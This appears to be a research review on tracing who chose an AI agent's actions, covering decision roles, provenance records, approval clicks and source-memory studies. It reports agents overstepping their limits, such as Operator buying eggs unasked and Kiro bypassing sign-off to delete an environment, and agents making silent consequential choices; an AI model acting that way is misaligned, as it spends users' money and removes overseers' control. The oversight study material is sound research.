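# Reconstructing who chose an AI agent's actions and why

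## What it means to ask who chose an action

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. A chatbot answers a question about hotels, while an agent can open a booking site, compare the rooms and pay for one. Researchers define agents differently. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards goals a user has specified. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe compound software that contains one or more AI models, and they count whoever makes the initial request as its user.

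An agent may take many steps between one user message and the next, and along the way it decides things the user never mentioned. Afterwards, the user can ask what the agent did, who chose to do it that way, and why.

It can be easier to establish what an agent did and who chose it than why. Wang and colleagues report the case of a journalist who asked Operator, OpenAI's browser-using agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for about $31 and charged his card. The charge shows what happened, and the journalist could tell who chose the purchase because he knew he had asked only for information. Wang and colleagues' account doesn't explain why the agent went from looking to buying. They sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into twelve kinds of failure. This one belongs to the largest group, 261 incidents in which the system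 went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Reported failures are a skewed sample, so the count does not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

People who use agents want these answers. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people, from non-technical users to expert deployers, about agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Participants wanted to know what the agent had touched and changed, and whether they should undo any of it. One wanted to see what had led to each change in order to tell "what was intentional and what was weird". That distinction involves who chose the change, because a user would interpret a change that followed from their own request very differently from one that followed from a web page.

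### Four roles in one verb

"The agent chose the hotel" can mean that the agent came up with the hotel, that it ruled out the others, that it gave the go-ahead, or that it made the booking. These are separate roles that different parties can hold.

Proposing means putting an option forward. Settling means narrowing the options to the one that will go ahead unless somebody objects. Approving means letting the settled option proceed while having the power to refuse it. Carrying out means performing the action.

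The economists Fama and Jensen drew a similar division in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), splitting decisions in organisations into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. Their "ratification" means choosing which proposals to implement, so it covers both settling and approving. That works for a board considering several proposals, but less well for a user who sees one option and a button to approve it, because the agent has by then done most of the choosing. Monitoring is roughly what a user does when looking back over a finished task.

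Fama and Jensen also hypothesised that when the people who initiate and implement decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, organisations that survive tend to give ratification and monitoring to somebody else. An agent with an approval button divides these steps the same way. The agent proposes actions and carries them out, while the user, whose money is at stake, approves them and reviews them afterwards. But this protects the user only if they do some checking before they approve.

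The developer largely decides how the roles are divided. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, and they describe five positions for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their running example, an agent writing a report may ask a consultant what the report should be like, whereas it selects a format itself before asking an approver to confirm it. Both users take part in the decision, but the consultant helps to make the choice and the approver can only accept or reject the agent's. Feng and colleagues consider the approver's position suited to tasks with many low-stakes decisions, and they list "meaningless rubber stamping" among its unsolved problems.

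Sometimes nobody actually fills the approver's role. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug and so bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. Kiro deleted and recreated a computing environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer's permissions allowed this action, but the engineer had not decided to take it.

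### Where a choice can come from

The roles describe who did what. A choice's *decision source* is where its content came from. The four main sources are the user's instruction, the agent's own judgement, a developer's default, and content the agent read. "Judgement" here means whatever the model worked out at that step, whether or not it deliberates as a person does.

A developer's default is a preset that applies when the user has expressed no preference. It may come from the company that trained the model or from the company that built the booking product around it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how the company's models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them. The model should generally comply, because the policy against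 abuse has lower authority than the request. When a default does apply, it would be a stretch to call the result the user's choice merely because the user could have changed it, since many users will not know that the default exists.

The content an agent reads, such as web pages, emails, documents and the output of other software, is supposed to have little authority. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the order of authority as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. But content can influence a choice even when it contains no instructions. An agent may book a hotel faster because the listing includes the words "only one room left", and anyone who looks only for instructions will miss that influence.

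Peng and Li use a finer list in their model of what triggers an agent's actions: the user's original instruction, a setup step in a skill (an add-on that extends what the agent can do), a value returned by a tool, an external web page or document, a retrieved memory, and a follow-on planning step. Most of these fit the four sources easily, but memory is harder to classify. A stored note that the user prefers cheap rooms may record something the user said or something the agent inferred from one earlier trip, and the source of the new choice depends on which it was.

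### A hotel near the venue

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a hotel near a conference venue for one night, for under $200. The agent searches a booking site and picks a hotel ten minutes' walk away. The hotel offers the same room for $189 with free cancellation or $168 without, and the agent selects the cheaper rate. A confirmation screen shows the hotel, date and price, with "non-refundable" in small type underneath, and an "approve" button. The user clicks the button, and the agent pays with the card on file.

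The booking is one action, but it contains at least four choices.

| Choice | Proposed by | Settled by | Approved by | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit: under $200 | User | User | No separate approval | Agent, by filtering the search |
| Hotel: this one | Agent | Agent | User, with the click | Agent |
| Refund terms: none | Agent, from the rates on the site | Agent | User, with the click | Agent |
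| Payment: in full, now, card on file | User, by asking for a booking | Agent, following the product's preset | User, with the click | Agent, through the payment service |

The price limit is the simple case. The user proposed it, settled it and needed nobody's permission, and its source is the user's instruction. But the user set only a maximum price. The room cost $168 rather than $189 because of the choice of rate.

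The user and the agent both contributed to the choice of hotel. The user narrowed the options by saying "near the venue", and the agent proposed one of them and settled on it. Most people would say that the agent picked the hotel, which is correct but incomplete. If the site put a sponsored listing at the top and the agent chose it for that reason, the choice also came partly from content the agent read.

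The refund terms are the hardest of the four to attribute, because the user said nothing about them. The agent may have judged that a lower price mattered more than flexibility. The developer may have preset the agent to take the cheapest rate that meets the request. Or the booking page may have labelled the non-refundable rate "best value". Each would produce the same booking and the same charge, so the user cannot tell from the outcome alone which one happened. The answer also depends on the available alternatives. If this room had been the only option and its refundable rate had been $215, the user's price limit would have excluded that rate. The instruction would then have settled the refund terms, even though the user had never thought about refunds.

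The click let the whole booking proceed, including the refund terms, so the user approved those terms but did not select them. If the screen had left out the words "non-refundable", the user would have approved a booking that happened to have that condition, which is weaker than approving the condition itself. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, raised a similar concern. They wanted an agent's actions to match what they had meant, as well as to be allowed. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Permission to spend up to $200 covers the non-refundable room, but it is not evidence that the user wanted one.

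Booking this room requires payment, so the decision to pay seems to be the user's, but the card came from a preset. If the hotel charges immediately for non-refundable rooms and on arrival for refundable ones, the choice of rate also determined when the payment was taken. The refund terms would then explain to the user why the money has already left the account.

### Decision provenance

To work any of this out afterwards, the user needs the history of each choice. The usual starting point is the definition of provenance in *PROV-DM* (2013), a model for describing where things came from, published by the World Wide Web Consortium, the standards body for the web. It defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, other items and activities that had a part in "producing, influencing, or delivering" an item, digital or otherwise. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support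 Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) applies the same wording to a decision. Such a record must let a reader trace an outcome back to what influenced it, assign responsibility for each action to software or to a person, and see what each activity contributed and when.

In their two cases, a bank rejecting a credit card application and a local authority allocating school places, the person asking for reasons took no part in the decision. A user who delegates a task to an agent does take part, so the definition needs to distinguish four roles. *Decision provenance* is therefore the history of a choice: who proposed it, who settled it, who approved it and who carried it out, on what information and for what reason.

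Records of what a system executed do not usually contain all this. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) notes that conventional provenance can show that one task produced an output and another used it. To understand why an AI-directed workflow took a particular path, a scientist may also need the version of the model, the exact input it received and the rule that turned its output into an action. In the hotel example, an action log, the surrounding software's list of the agent's tool calls, could show that the agent booked the $168 rate but not why it passed over the $189 one. A decision record is an entry made to hold that kind of information. Huynh and colleagues point out that even a complete history is not an explanation until someone extracts the relevant parts and presents them in a form the user can follow.

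In the sections below, an agent is always an AI system, and an *attribution* is a person's answer to the question of who made a choice. An attribution is accurate when it matches the decision source. In PROV-DM, by contrast, an "agent" is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, including people and companies, and "attribution" ascribes a thing to such an agent.

### Origin, responsibility and blame

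"Whose decision was this?" can mean where a choice came from, who has to answer for it, or whether anyone deserves blame, which is partly why people easily confuse these questions. The first is a question of fact, and the second is about duties. The third depends on what the people involved knew and what they could reasonably have checked.

When a user delegates a task to an agent, the user may have to answer for a choice the agent made. Under W3C's definition of delegation, whoever delegates a task "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work". W3C gives the example of a student who publishes a web page for a university department. It may not matter which student published the page, but it may matter a great deal that the department told the student to do it. Wang and colleagues include the case of an A$440,000 report that Deloitte, the consulting firm, prepared for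 an Australian government department with the help of AI. The software fabricated references, which an academic outside the firm spotted after publication, but Deloitte was still responsible for the report.

Responsibility can also fall on people who never saw the task. Wang and colleagues argue that when a failure comes from limits on what a user could see, stop or undo, whoever configured the system is partly responsible. If the hotel product hid the refund terms, its developer shares responsibility even if the choice came from the agent's judgement.

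*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), a position paper, argues that responsibility is traceable in practice only with explicit provenance. It also reports preliminary experiments in estimating how much different components contributed causally to an outcome. The argument is persuasive because it is hard to assign responsibility sensibly without knowing what happened. But an estimate of causal contribution does not settle who owes whom a refund, because that takes a rule or an agreement about who bears which losses.

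For the same reason, accepting responsibility for an action is poor evidence that someone knows who chose it. A user who says "my fault, I clicked approve" may be right that they have to bear the cost. But if they also believe they selected the non-refundable rate, they are wrong, and their willingness to take the blame makes the mistake harder to notice.

Accurate attributions have practical uses. To correct an error, the user has to know what to change. If the request was vague, a clearer instruction will help, but if a preset caused the error, the user has to override it or switch it off. Someone who discloses the use of AI in their work needs to know which choices the AI made, since "I used an agent" could cover anything from correcting spelling to deciding the conclusion. A user who disputes a purchase has to say what they asked for and what they approved, which differ in the hotel room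 example.

The next sections cover how users notice that there was a choice, remember where it came from, and judge their own part in it, and then how users and agents explain it afterwards. Later sections cover traces of the agent's steps, records designed to show who chose an action, ways to measure whether attributions are right, and what the evidence supports.

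## Choices the user never noticed

The user in the hotel example can say who chose the refund terms only if they know there was a choice. Suppose the booking product shows no confirmation screen. The request doesn't specify refund terms, so the agent has to pick between the two rates, and it takes the cheaper one. Its closing message, "Room booked, $168", is true but gives the user no reason to suspect there was a refundable rate. A week later, they remember asking for a hotel and getting one, but not the refund terms, because they never learned them.

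The user could have mentioned refunds, or the agent could have asked about them or listed the rate it didn't choose in its closing message. When none of that happens, the user has handed over a decision without knowing it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes the same problem in programming, where developers hand over design decisions to agents, often without realising it.

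Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) came close to observing this directly in *Morae*. Four blind or low-vision people used a browser agent for a week on tasks such as shopping, booking travel and editing documents. The agent reported finishing 484 of their 576 feasible requests. In 182 of those, the request left open something that mattered, and the agent carried on anyway. In 107 cases it left fields empty or at their preset values, for instance when someone named two airports but not the type of ticket. In the other 75, several options fitted the request equally well and the agent picked one. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours or their better ratings.

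Peng and colleagues interviewed the participants afterwards and found that in 95% of the ambiguous cases, participants had not realised there were several valid options. "Without this interview I wouldn't know there were several choices", one of them said. The interviews covered only three ambiguous tasks per person, so the figure is better read as "nearly always" than as a precise rate. A sighted user watching the screen might have noticed the other flavours, but one who had left the agent to work alone would have had little more information than the participants did.

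### Three ways to lose track of a choice

A user may be unable to say who made a choice because they approved it without understanding it, noticed it but later forgot it, or never saw it.

| Case | In the hotel example | What could still supply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never seen | The agent took the non-refundable rate and reported only the price | A log or record, since the user's memory holds nothing about it |
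| Approved without being understood | "Non-refundable" was on the screen, and the user clicked without taking it in | A copy of the screen, along with evidence of what the user took from it |
| Seen and later forgotten | The user read the terms, accepted them and no longer recalls doing so | Possibly just a reminder, such as the confirmation email |

In each of these cases, the user may say they don't remember choosing a non-refundable room, and that answer doesn't show whether they once knew. The studies of researchers and developers below mostly concern choices that people either never saw or approved without understanding. They did not test whether people forget choices they once noticed.

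### Coming back to a long run

An agent that works for hours makes more of these choices. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or nearly so, in fields from machine learning to neuroscience. Their agents' runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours, and they typically needed between half an hour and more than two hours to make sense of the results. All 12 described difficulty working out what the agent had chosen and why.

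A written plan did not solve this, because it set the overall task but left open which directions to pursue, which hypotheses to put first and how to resolve ambiguities. One participant described "forks in the road" where the agent silently picked one of five possible decisions. He called the pick "a matter of taste" and thought the agent should have told him. Another participant confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, and only later found an implementation error that had affected the result.

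Some of the most damaging choices were tiny. One participant discovered by accident that an experiment's code set a sampling limit of 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that one incorrect if-statement, a line that makes a step depend on a condition, had invalidated a whole experiment. The if-statement was plainly a mistake, but the sampling limit may have been deliberate, because 20 is a sensible number for a quick trial. An agent might set such a limit on purpose and never restore the full number, or it might get the number wrong, and the participant would need the history of that line to know which.

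The participant found the if-statement only because they knew the field well enough to be suspicious of the result. A choice that led to a plausible result would probably have gone unnoticed. This suggests that the interviews understate the problem, since people can only report choices they eventually found.

However, Suh and colleagues were looking for difficulties. They held the interviews to design Atlas, an interface for reviewing long runs, which participants in a later study rated above a standard chat workspace. The interviewees were twelve heavy users recalling their own troubles, so their accounts can establish that people miss consequential choices, but not how often. All twelve reported delegating less when they couldn't see whether the agent's decisions were relevant to their research question.

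### Checking the result

A user who misses a choice while the agent is working may also miss it on review, because people often review something other than what the agent did. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time. Afterwards, many treated its plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and tended to trust the agent when it used a language or library they didn't know.

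Relying on the plan is risky because, as the Atlas participant discovered, an agent can follow a plan and still make a bad choice that the plan didn't cover. One of the developers described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and decided differently elsewhere. Tests also check only what somebody thought to test, so a program can pass them all and still have a design its owner would have rejected.

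These developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it fairly safe to skip monitoring. Their practices in mid-2025 may differ from those of people who now leave agents running overnight, although longer runs also give people more to review.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people review an agent's work. In a laboratory study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants resolved the defect in only 28 of 71 usable cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

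Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements in only 40. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases and recognised what it meant in 30.

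Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so a larger study is needed to test the apparent drop. Resolution rates also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers picked.

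Choices like the non-refundable room may also be harder to catch than defects, although the experiment didn't test that. Participants could compare the agent's code with the written requirement it broke, but the room breaks no requirement.

### What an approval click proves

When a product does ask for approval, its log may record that the user approved the action, but this does not by itself prove that the user chose it.

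Users may approve an agent's actions without looking at them closely, even if they review its code carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference small enough to be chance. These actions included running commands, reading sensitive files and connecting to outside services, and their effects may never appear in the finished code. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited logs of agent actions, so many would have little to consult later.

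Half the respondents also agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These are self-reports, and Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. Still, a deliberate approval doesn't necessarily show that the user understood what they approved.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of requests to perform individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. People may pay more attention to a plan, or a plan may contain more to disagree with. Most individual requests are probably routine, so a high approval rate isn't by itself a sign of carelessness.

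An experiment in the same article separates these possibilities better. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. Even so, most testers approved a command they would presumably have refused if they had noticed what it said.

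If people approve 97% of ordinary requests and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval is only about 1.1 times as likely when the request is ordinary, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the user would want the action. A refusal is about 4.5 times as likely when the request is dangerous, which makes it much better evidence that somebody was paying attention. The two approval rates come from different groups of people, so the exact ratios mean little, but a refusal would still be more informative than an approval from anyone who approves nearly everything.

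*Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's remit went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns software makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. For example, a user may have approved ten non-refundable bookings because they were tired, not because they prefer such bookings.

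An approval shows that someone using the account let an action go ahead, but not that they read the request or knew what else was available. It is better evidence that the user chose the action when the screen shows real alternatives. One Atlas participant described an agent that sometimes laid out several options with reasons for each. The participant followed its top recommendation 80% of the time, but had seen the other options and sometimes took one of them.

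In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the user's approval click with automated review as the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. In its tests the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. Automated review may well be safer, but the user doesn't individually approve the actions it allows and may never learn that they happened.

### Which choices to bring to the user

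None of this means that users should review every choice. People delegate tasks to avoid doing so, and someone who did might as well do the work themselves. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex to follow in full. People also differ in what they want to keep. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios, found that willingness to delegate depended strongly on the task. In their written answers, respondents favoured letting an AI do substantial parts of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

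Questions from the agent have drawbacks too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a classification of the ways delegation goes wrong, includes agents that ask too much as well as those that ask too little. Peng and colleagues encountered this trade-off with Morae, an agent they built to pause when a user's preference is unclear. They compared it with OpenAI's Operator on 256 tasks, half of which called for a pause. Morae succeeded on 65.6% of the tasks that needed a pause, compared with Operator's 50.8%, but on only 44.8% of the others, compared with Operator's 55.5%. About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong moment. In a separate study with ten blind or low-vision users, however, Morae helped people end up with options that better matched their preferences.

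Asking about trivial choices could also cause users to miss an important one if they pay less attention after dozens of requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The agent therefore has to be selective even if the user is willing to answer.

Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they asked wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. Sixty-five per cent stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A system that asks only about dangerous actions would miss much of what these developers wanted to correct.

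A choice seems worth telling the user about when another reasonable option would have made a real difference to them and the agent has no good way to know which they would prefer. The refund terms meet both conditions, because the two rates differ by $21 and only the user knows how likely they are to cancel. The order in which the agent opened the hotel listings usually isn't worth mentioning, unless it determined which hotel the agent booked.

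Whether the agent should interrupt the user to ask about a choice depends mainly on whether the user can undo it. The agent should ask before paying for a non-refundable room, because afterward it is too late. It could mention a sample size of 20 in the report it writes when it finishes, because the researcher can run the experiment again. But if the experiment takes 19 hours, it would be worth interrupting the researcher to ask first.

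All of this relies on the agent recognising that the user left something open, which current systems do unevenly. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with requirements the user hadn't stated, such as privacy or accessibility needs. The best model passed 48.3% of them. Newer models may do better, but an agent that overlooks a requirement can't ask about it or list it in its report. A user who reads the agent's list of decisions may then assume it is complete.

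## Remembering whether an idea was one's own

Suppose the user in the hotel example did notice the refund terms and discussed the booking with the agent. One of them suggested giving up free cancellation to save $21, and the other agreed. A month later, the user has to cancel and remembers the conversation but not who made the suggestion.

This user has *item memory*, the memory of having met or worked on something, but lacks *source memory*, the memory of where it came from. People can remember something well and still lose track of its source, and working with AI seems to make that more likely.

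### How people work out where a memory came from

According to the source monitoring framework, which the psychologists Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*, memories carry no label for their source. When people remember something, they infer its source from other details they stored at the time (Lange, Hollins and Bach, 2017, *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*).

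Those details include what something looked or sounded like, where and when it happened, and the mental effort that went into it. A user who remembers weighing $21 against the chance of cancelling has good reason to think the choice was theirs. If they remember reading the suggestion in a chat window, the idea was probably the agent's. When they remember neither, they may rely on fluency, which is how easily something comes to mind. Fluency is a poor guide because an idea can come to mind easily just from being read several times.

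People make mistakes about whose idea something was when they didn't take in the details, don't examine them when remembering, or remember similar details from two sources. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports three experiments on how often people mistake other people's answers for their own. Similarity between the sources, distraction and the setting in which people tried to remember all affected how often this happened. Working with an agent creates some of the same conditions, because the user's words and the agent's often appear as text in one window, and the user may be busy with something else while the agent works.

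Mental effort also helps people remember the thing itself. They usually remember what they produced better than what they read, heard or watched, which psychologists call the generation effect. In one of Lange and colleagues' experiments, 35 people took turns with a partner to make letters and other shapes with their bodies. Each participant made up 45 poses and watched the partner, who secretly worked for the researchers, perform another 45. The next day, participants asked to repeat their own poses managed about 24 on average, while those asked to repeat the partner's managed about 16. The participants had both invented and performed their own poses, so the experiment can't show how much each helped.

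If this carries over to agents, users should remember their instructions better than the choices the agent made for them. But people who remembered a pose didn't always remember whose it was. Each group also produced about eight poses that belonged to the wrong person. People may have reinvented some of these by chance, since the number of ways to form a letter such as A with one's arms is limited.

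### Claiming ideas and giving them away

In 1989, Brown and Murphy ran the classic experiment on unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, in which people mistake someone else's idea for their own. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall their own examples, and afterwards to think of ones nobody had mentioned. According to the psychologist Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian (2014), 75% of participants recalled at least one example that wasn't theirs, and 70% offered at least one old example as new.

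The 75% figure makes the mistake sound more common than it was. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a rate of 3% to 9% of cases. At that rate, most participants would make the mistake at least once if each gave many answers. Hollins, Lange and colleagues also point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016) that Brown and Murphy required participants to recall as many examples as they had originally given. Some may have filled the gaps with answers they knew were somebody else's.

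Landau and Marsh (1997), in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, describe the usual laboratory method as this same sequence of tasks, with a puzzle and a partner. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), the partner was a computer. People took turns with it to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The task was also different, so the computer may not have been the reason.

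People are much more likely to claim an idea as their own after they have worked on it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked students in groups of four to think of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student then took half the group's ideas and wrote three improvements to each, pictured another quarter, and did nothing with the rest. A week later they tried to recall their own ideas. They could leave blanks, and the researchers told them not to guess.

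Each quarter of the ideas included about 12 from other people. On average, students claimed as their own about 1.4 of the 12 they had improved, 0.5 of those they had pictured and 0.3 of those they had left alone. In a second experiment, with ideas for improving the university and city, they claimed 1.6 of the improved ideas and 0.6 of the untouched ones. Students claimed only a minority of other people's ideas, but improving an idea more than doubled the rate in both experiments.

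Students who had improved an idea for an older adult claimed it as their own as often as those who had improved it for themselves, although Perfect and Stark had suspected that people might claim ideas they had adapted to their own lives. In earlier experiments they describe, picturing an idea that somebody else had improved did not change how often people claimed it, and people still claimed ideas they had improved when offered money to avoid the mistake. Their explanation is that improving an idea takes much the same mental work as thinking of it, so people who later remember the work conclude that the idea was theirs.

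People also credit their own ideas to others, which Brown and Murphy's method couldn't detect because it never asked participants to recall anyone else's ideas. Hollins and colleagues had people work in pairs and asked some of them to recall their partner's answers. Those participants often included their own. According to Lange and colleagues, people in that research made this error at about twice the rate at which they claimed their partner's answers. In an earlier experiment that Hollins and colleagues describe, the pattern was the same for ideas nobody had improved but reversed for ideas participants had worked on.

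People's beliefs about who contributed most also affect whom they credit with an idea. Hollins and colleagues describe experiments with groups of different sizes, in which participants who had supplied a larger share of the ideas claimed more of other people's ideas and credited fewer of their own to others. Guessing by share is reasonable, since an idea whose source someone has forgotten probably came from somebody else if the group was large. By the same reasoning, a user who thinks an agent does nearly everything may credit it with choices they made themselves, while a user who thinks of it as a tool for carrying out instructions may claim choices the agent made.

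### An experiment with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether people remember what they made with AI. The 184 participants were adults in the US and the UK, and about three-quarters used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant entered five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans, describing each idea in a few keywords. They then produced one sentence about each of the 40 ideas.

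Participants had access to a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, for half the ideas and half the sentences. There were four combinations, since the idea and the wording could each come from the participant alone or from work with the chatbot. When the chatbot was available for an idea, participants had to paste in text from its replies and could edit it only by deleting parts. When it wasn't, the software blocked pasting. An "AI idea" here was therefore one the participant asked for, selected and pasted. For example, one participant took "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot, then wrote their own sentence about buildings, roads and utilities that can withstand storms.

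About a week later, participants saw the 40 sentences again, without the original keywords and mixed with 20 sentences they had never seen. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about remembering their earlier work. For each sentence, participants said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and answered the same question about the wording. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

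Participants remembered fairly well which sentences they had worked on, recognising 87% of them, but they also claimed to recognise about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen. Using AI made recognition somewhat less likely. Zindulka and colleagues estimated that participants recognised 97.3% of the sentences they had written themselves about an AI idea, but 87.9% of those for which the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the wording.

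They were much worse at remembering where the ideas had come from:

| Idea | Wording | Correct about the idea | Correct about the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |

Participants who had put an AI idea into their own words were right about whose idea it was only 37.7% of the time. In the other 62% or so of cases, they said it was theirs. If they had forgotten and had no leaning either way, they would have been right about half the time, so something was leading them towards the wrong answer.

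Participants probably relied on the wording, because they had to judge the origin of an idea while looking at a sentence, and a sentence in their own style suggests an idea of their own. When they had written the sentence, they claimed 92% of their own ideas and 62% of the chatbot's as their own. When the chatbot had written it, they claimed 64% of their own and 21% of the chatbot's. Who wrote the sentence therefore changed their answers by 28 to 42 percentage points, almost as much as where the idea came from (30 to 43 points).

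This makes the higher scores for consistent workflows less impressive. A participant who remembered nothing about the idea, and assumed it came from the same place as the wording, would have been right every time in the first two rows of the table and wrong every time in the others. Some of the 79.3% may come from that assumption. If so, Zindulka and colleagues' recommendation of consistent workflows to people who have to rely on memory is weaker, because using AI for everything makes their guesses correct more than it helps them remember.

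The effort of writing the sentence may also have mattered. Turning "Resilient Infrastructure" into a sentence about roads and storms resembles what Perfect and Stark's students did when they improved an idea, and it led to the same kind of mistake. The experiment can't separate this effect from the influence of the wording on the screen. Researchers could separate them by showing participants the original keywords instead of the sentences.

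Some of the 62% may also reflect different views about who deserves credit. A participant who asked the chatbot for ideas, chose one and developed it might sincerely say they came up with it. The question offered only "on my own" or "with AI support", so it didn't distinguish this opinion from a mistaken memory. This matters for agents because people can easily confuse proposing an option with choosing it.

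Participants did better on the wording, which they could inspect. Afterwards, 58% said they had looked for clues such as tone, grammar or length. Zindulka and colleagues argue that memory must have helped too, because people in other studies could tell AI text from human text only 50% to 55% of the time. However, recognising one's own writing is presumably easier than telling a stranger's from a chatbot's. Still, Zindulka and colleagues' statistical model of guessing supports a role for memory. It also suggests that people who had forgotten the source tended to claim ideas as their own but credit sentences to the AI.

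These results also show that a person's claim to an idea can be weak evidence that the idea was theirs. Half the ideas in the experiment were the participants' own and half came from an AI. When participants had written a sentence themselves and claimed that the idea was also theirs, they were right only about 60% of the time. In work where most of the ideas come from an AI, the same tendency would make such claims even less reliable.

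### Confidence was little help

Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. They were somewhat less confident in their answers when AI had been involved, averaging about 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had worked alone. But they were about as confident about AI ideas they had written up themselves, which they usually got wrong, as about their own ideas that the chatbot had written up, which they usually got right.

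When participants had worked without AI, they were about 11 points more confident in their correct answers about where ideas came from than in their wrong ones. The gap was 5 points when AI had supplied both the idea and the wording. In the mixed workflows, where one supplied the idea and the other the wording, it was under 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. For AI ideas in the participant's own words, higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy, though the relationship was very weak. Asking people how sure they were would therefore have barely helped to identify mistakes in the mixed workflows, where mistakes were most common.

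Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for the wording than for the idea. Participants were 5.5 to 11 points more confident when they were right about the wording, whichever combination they had used. This may be because they could check the sentence in front of them but had no comparable evidence about the idea.

At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. On average they overestimated, with a ratio of estimated to actual performance of 1.12 for ideas and 1.06 for wording. At a ratio of 1.12, someone who got half the answers right would have estimated 56%. These ratios are approximate because the actual scores included rejecting sentences participants had never seen, which the question didn't clearly cover. The overconfidence was modest, but a more serious problem was that participants who gave higher estimates for ideas hadn't reliably done better.

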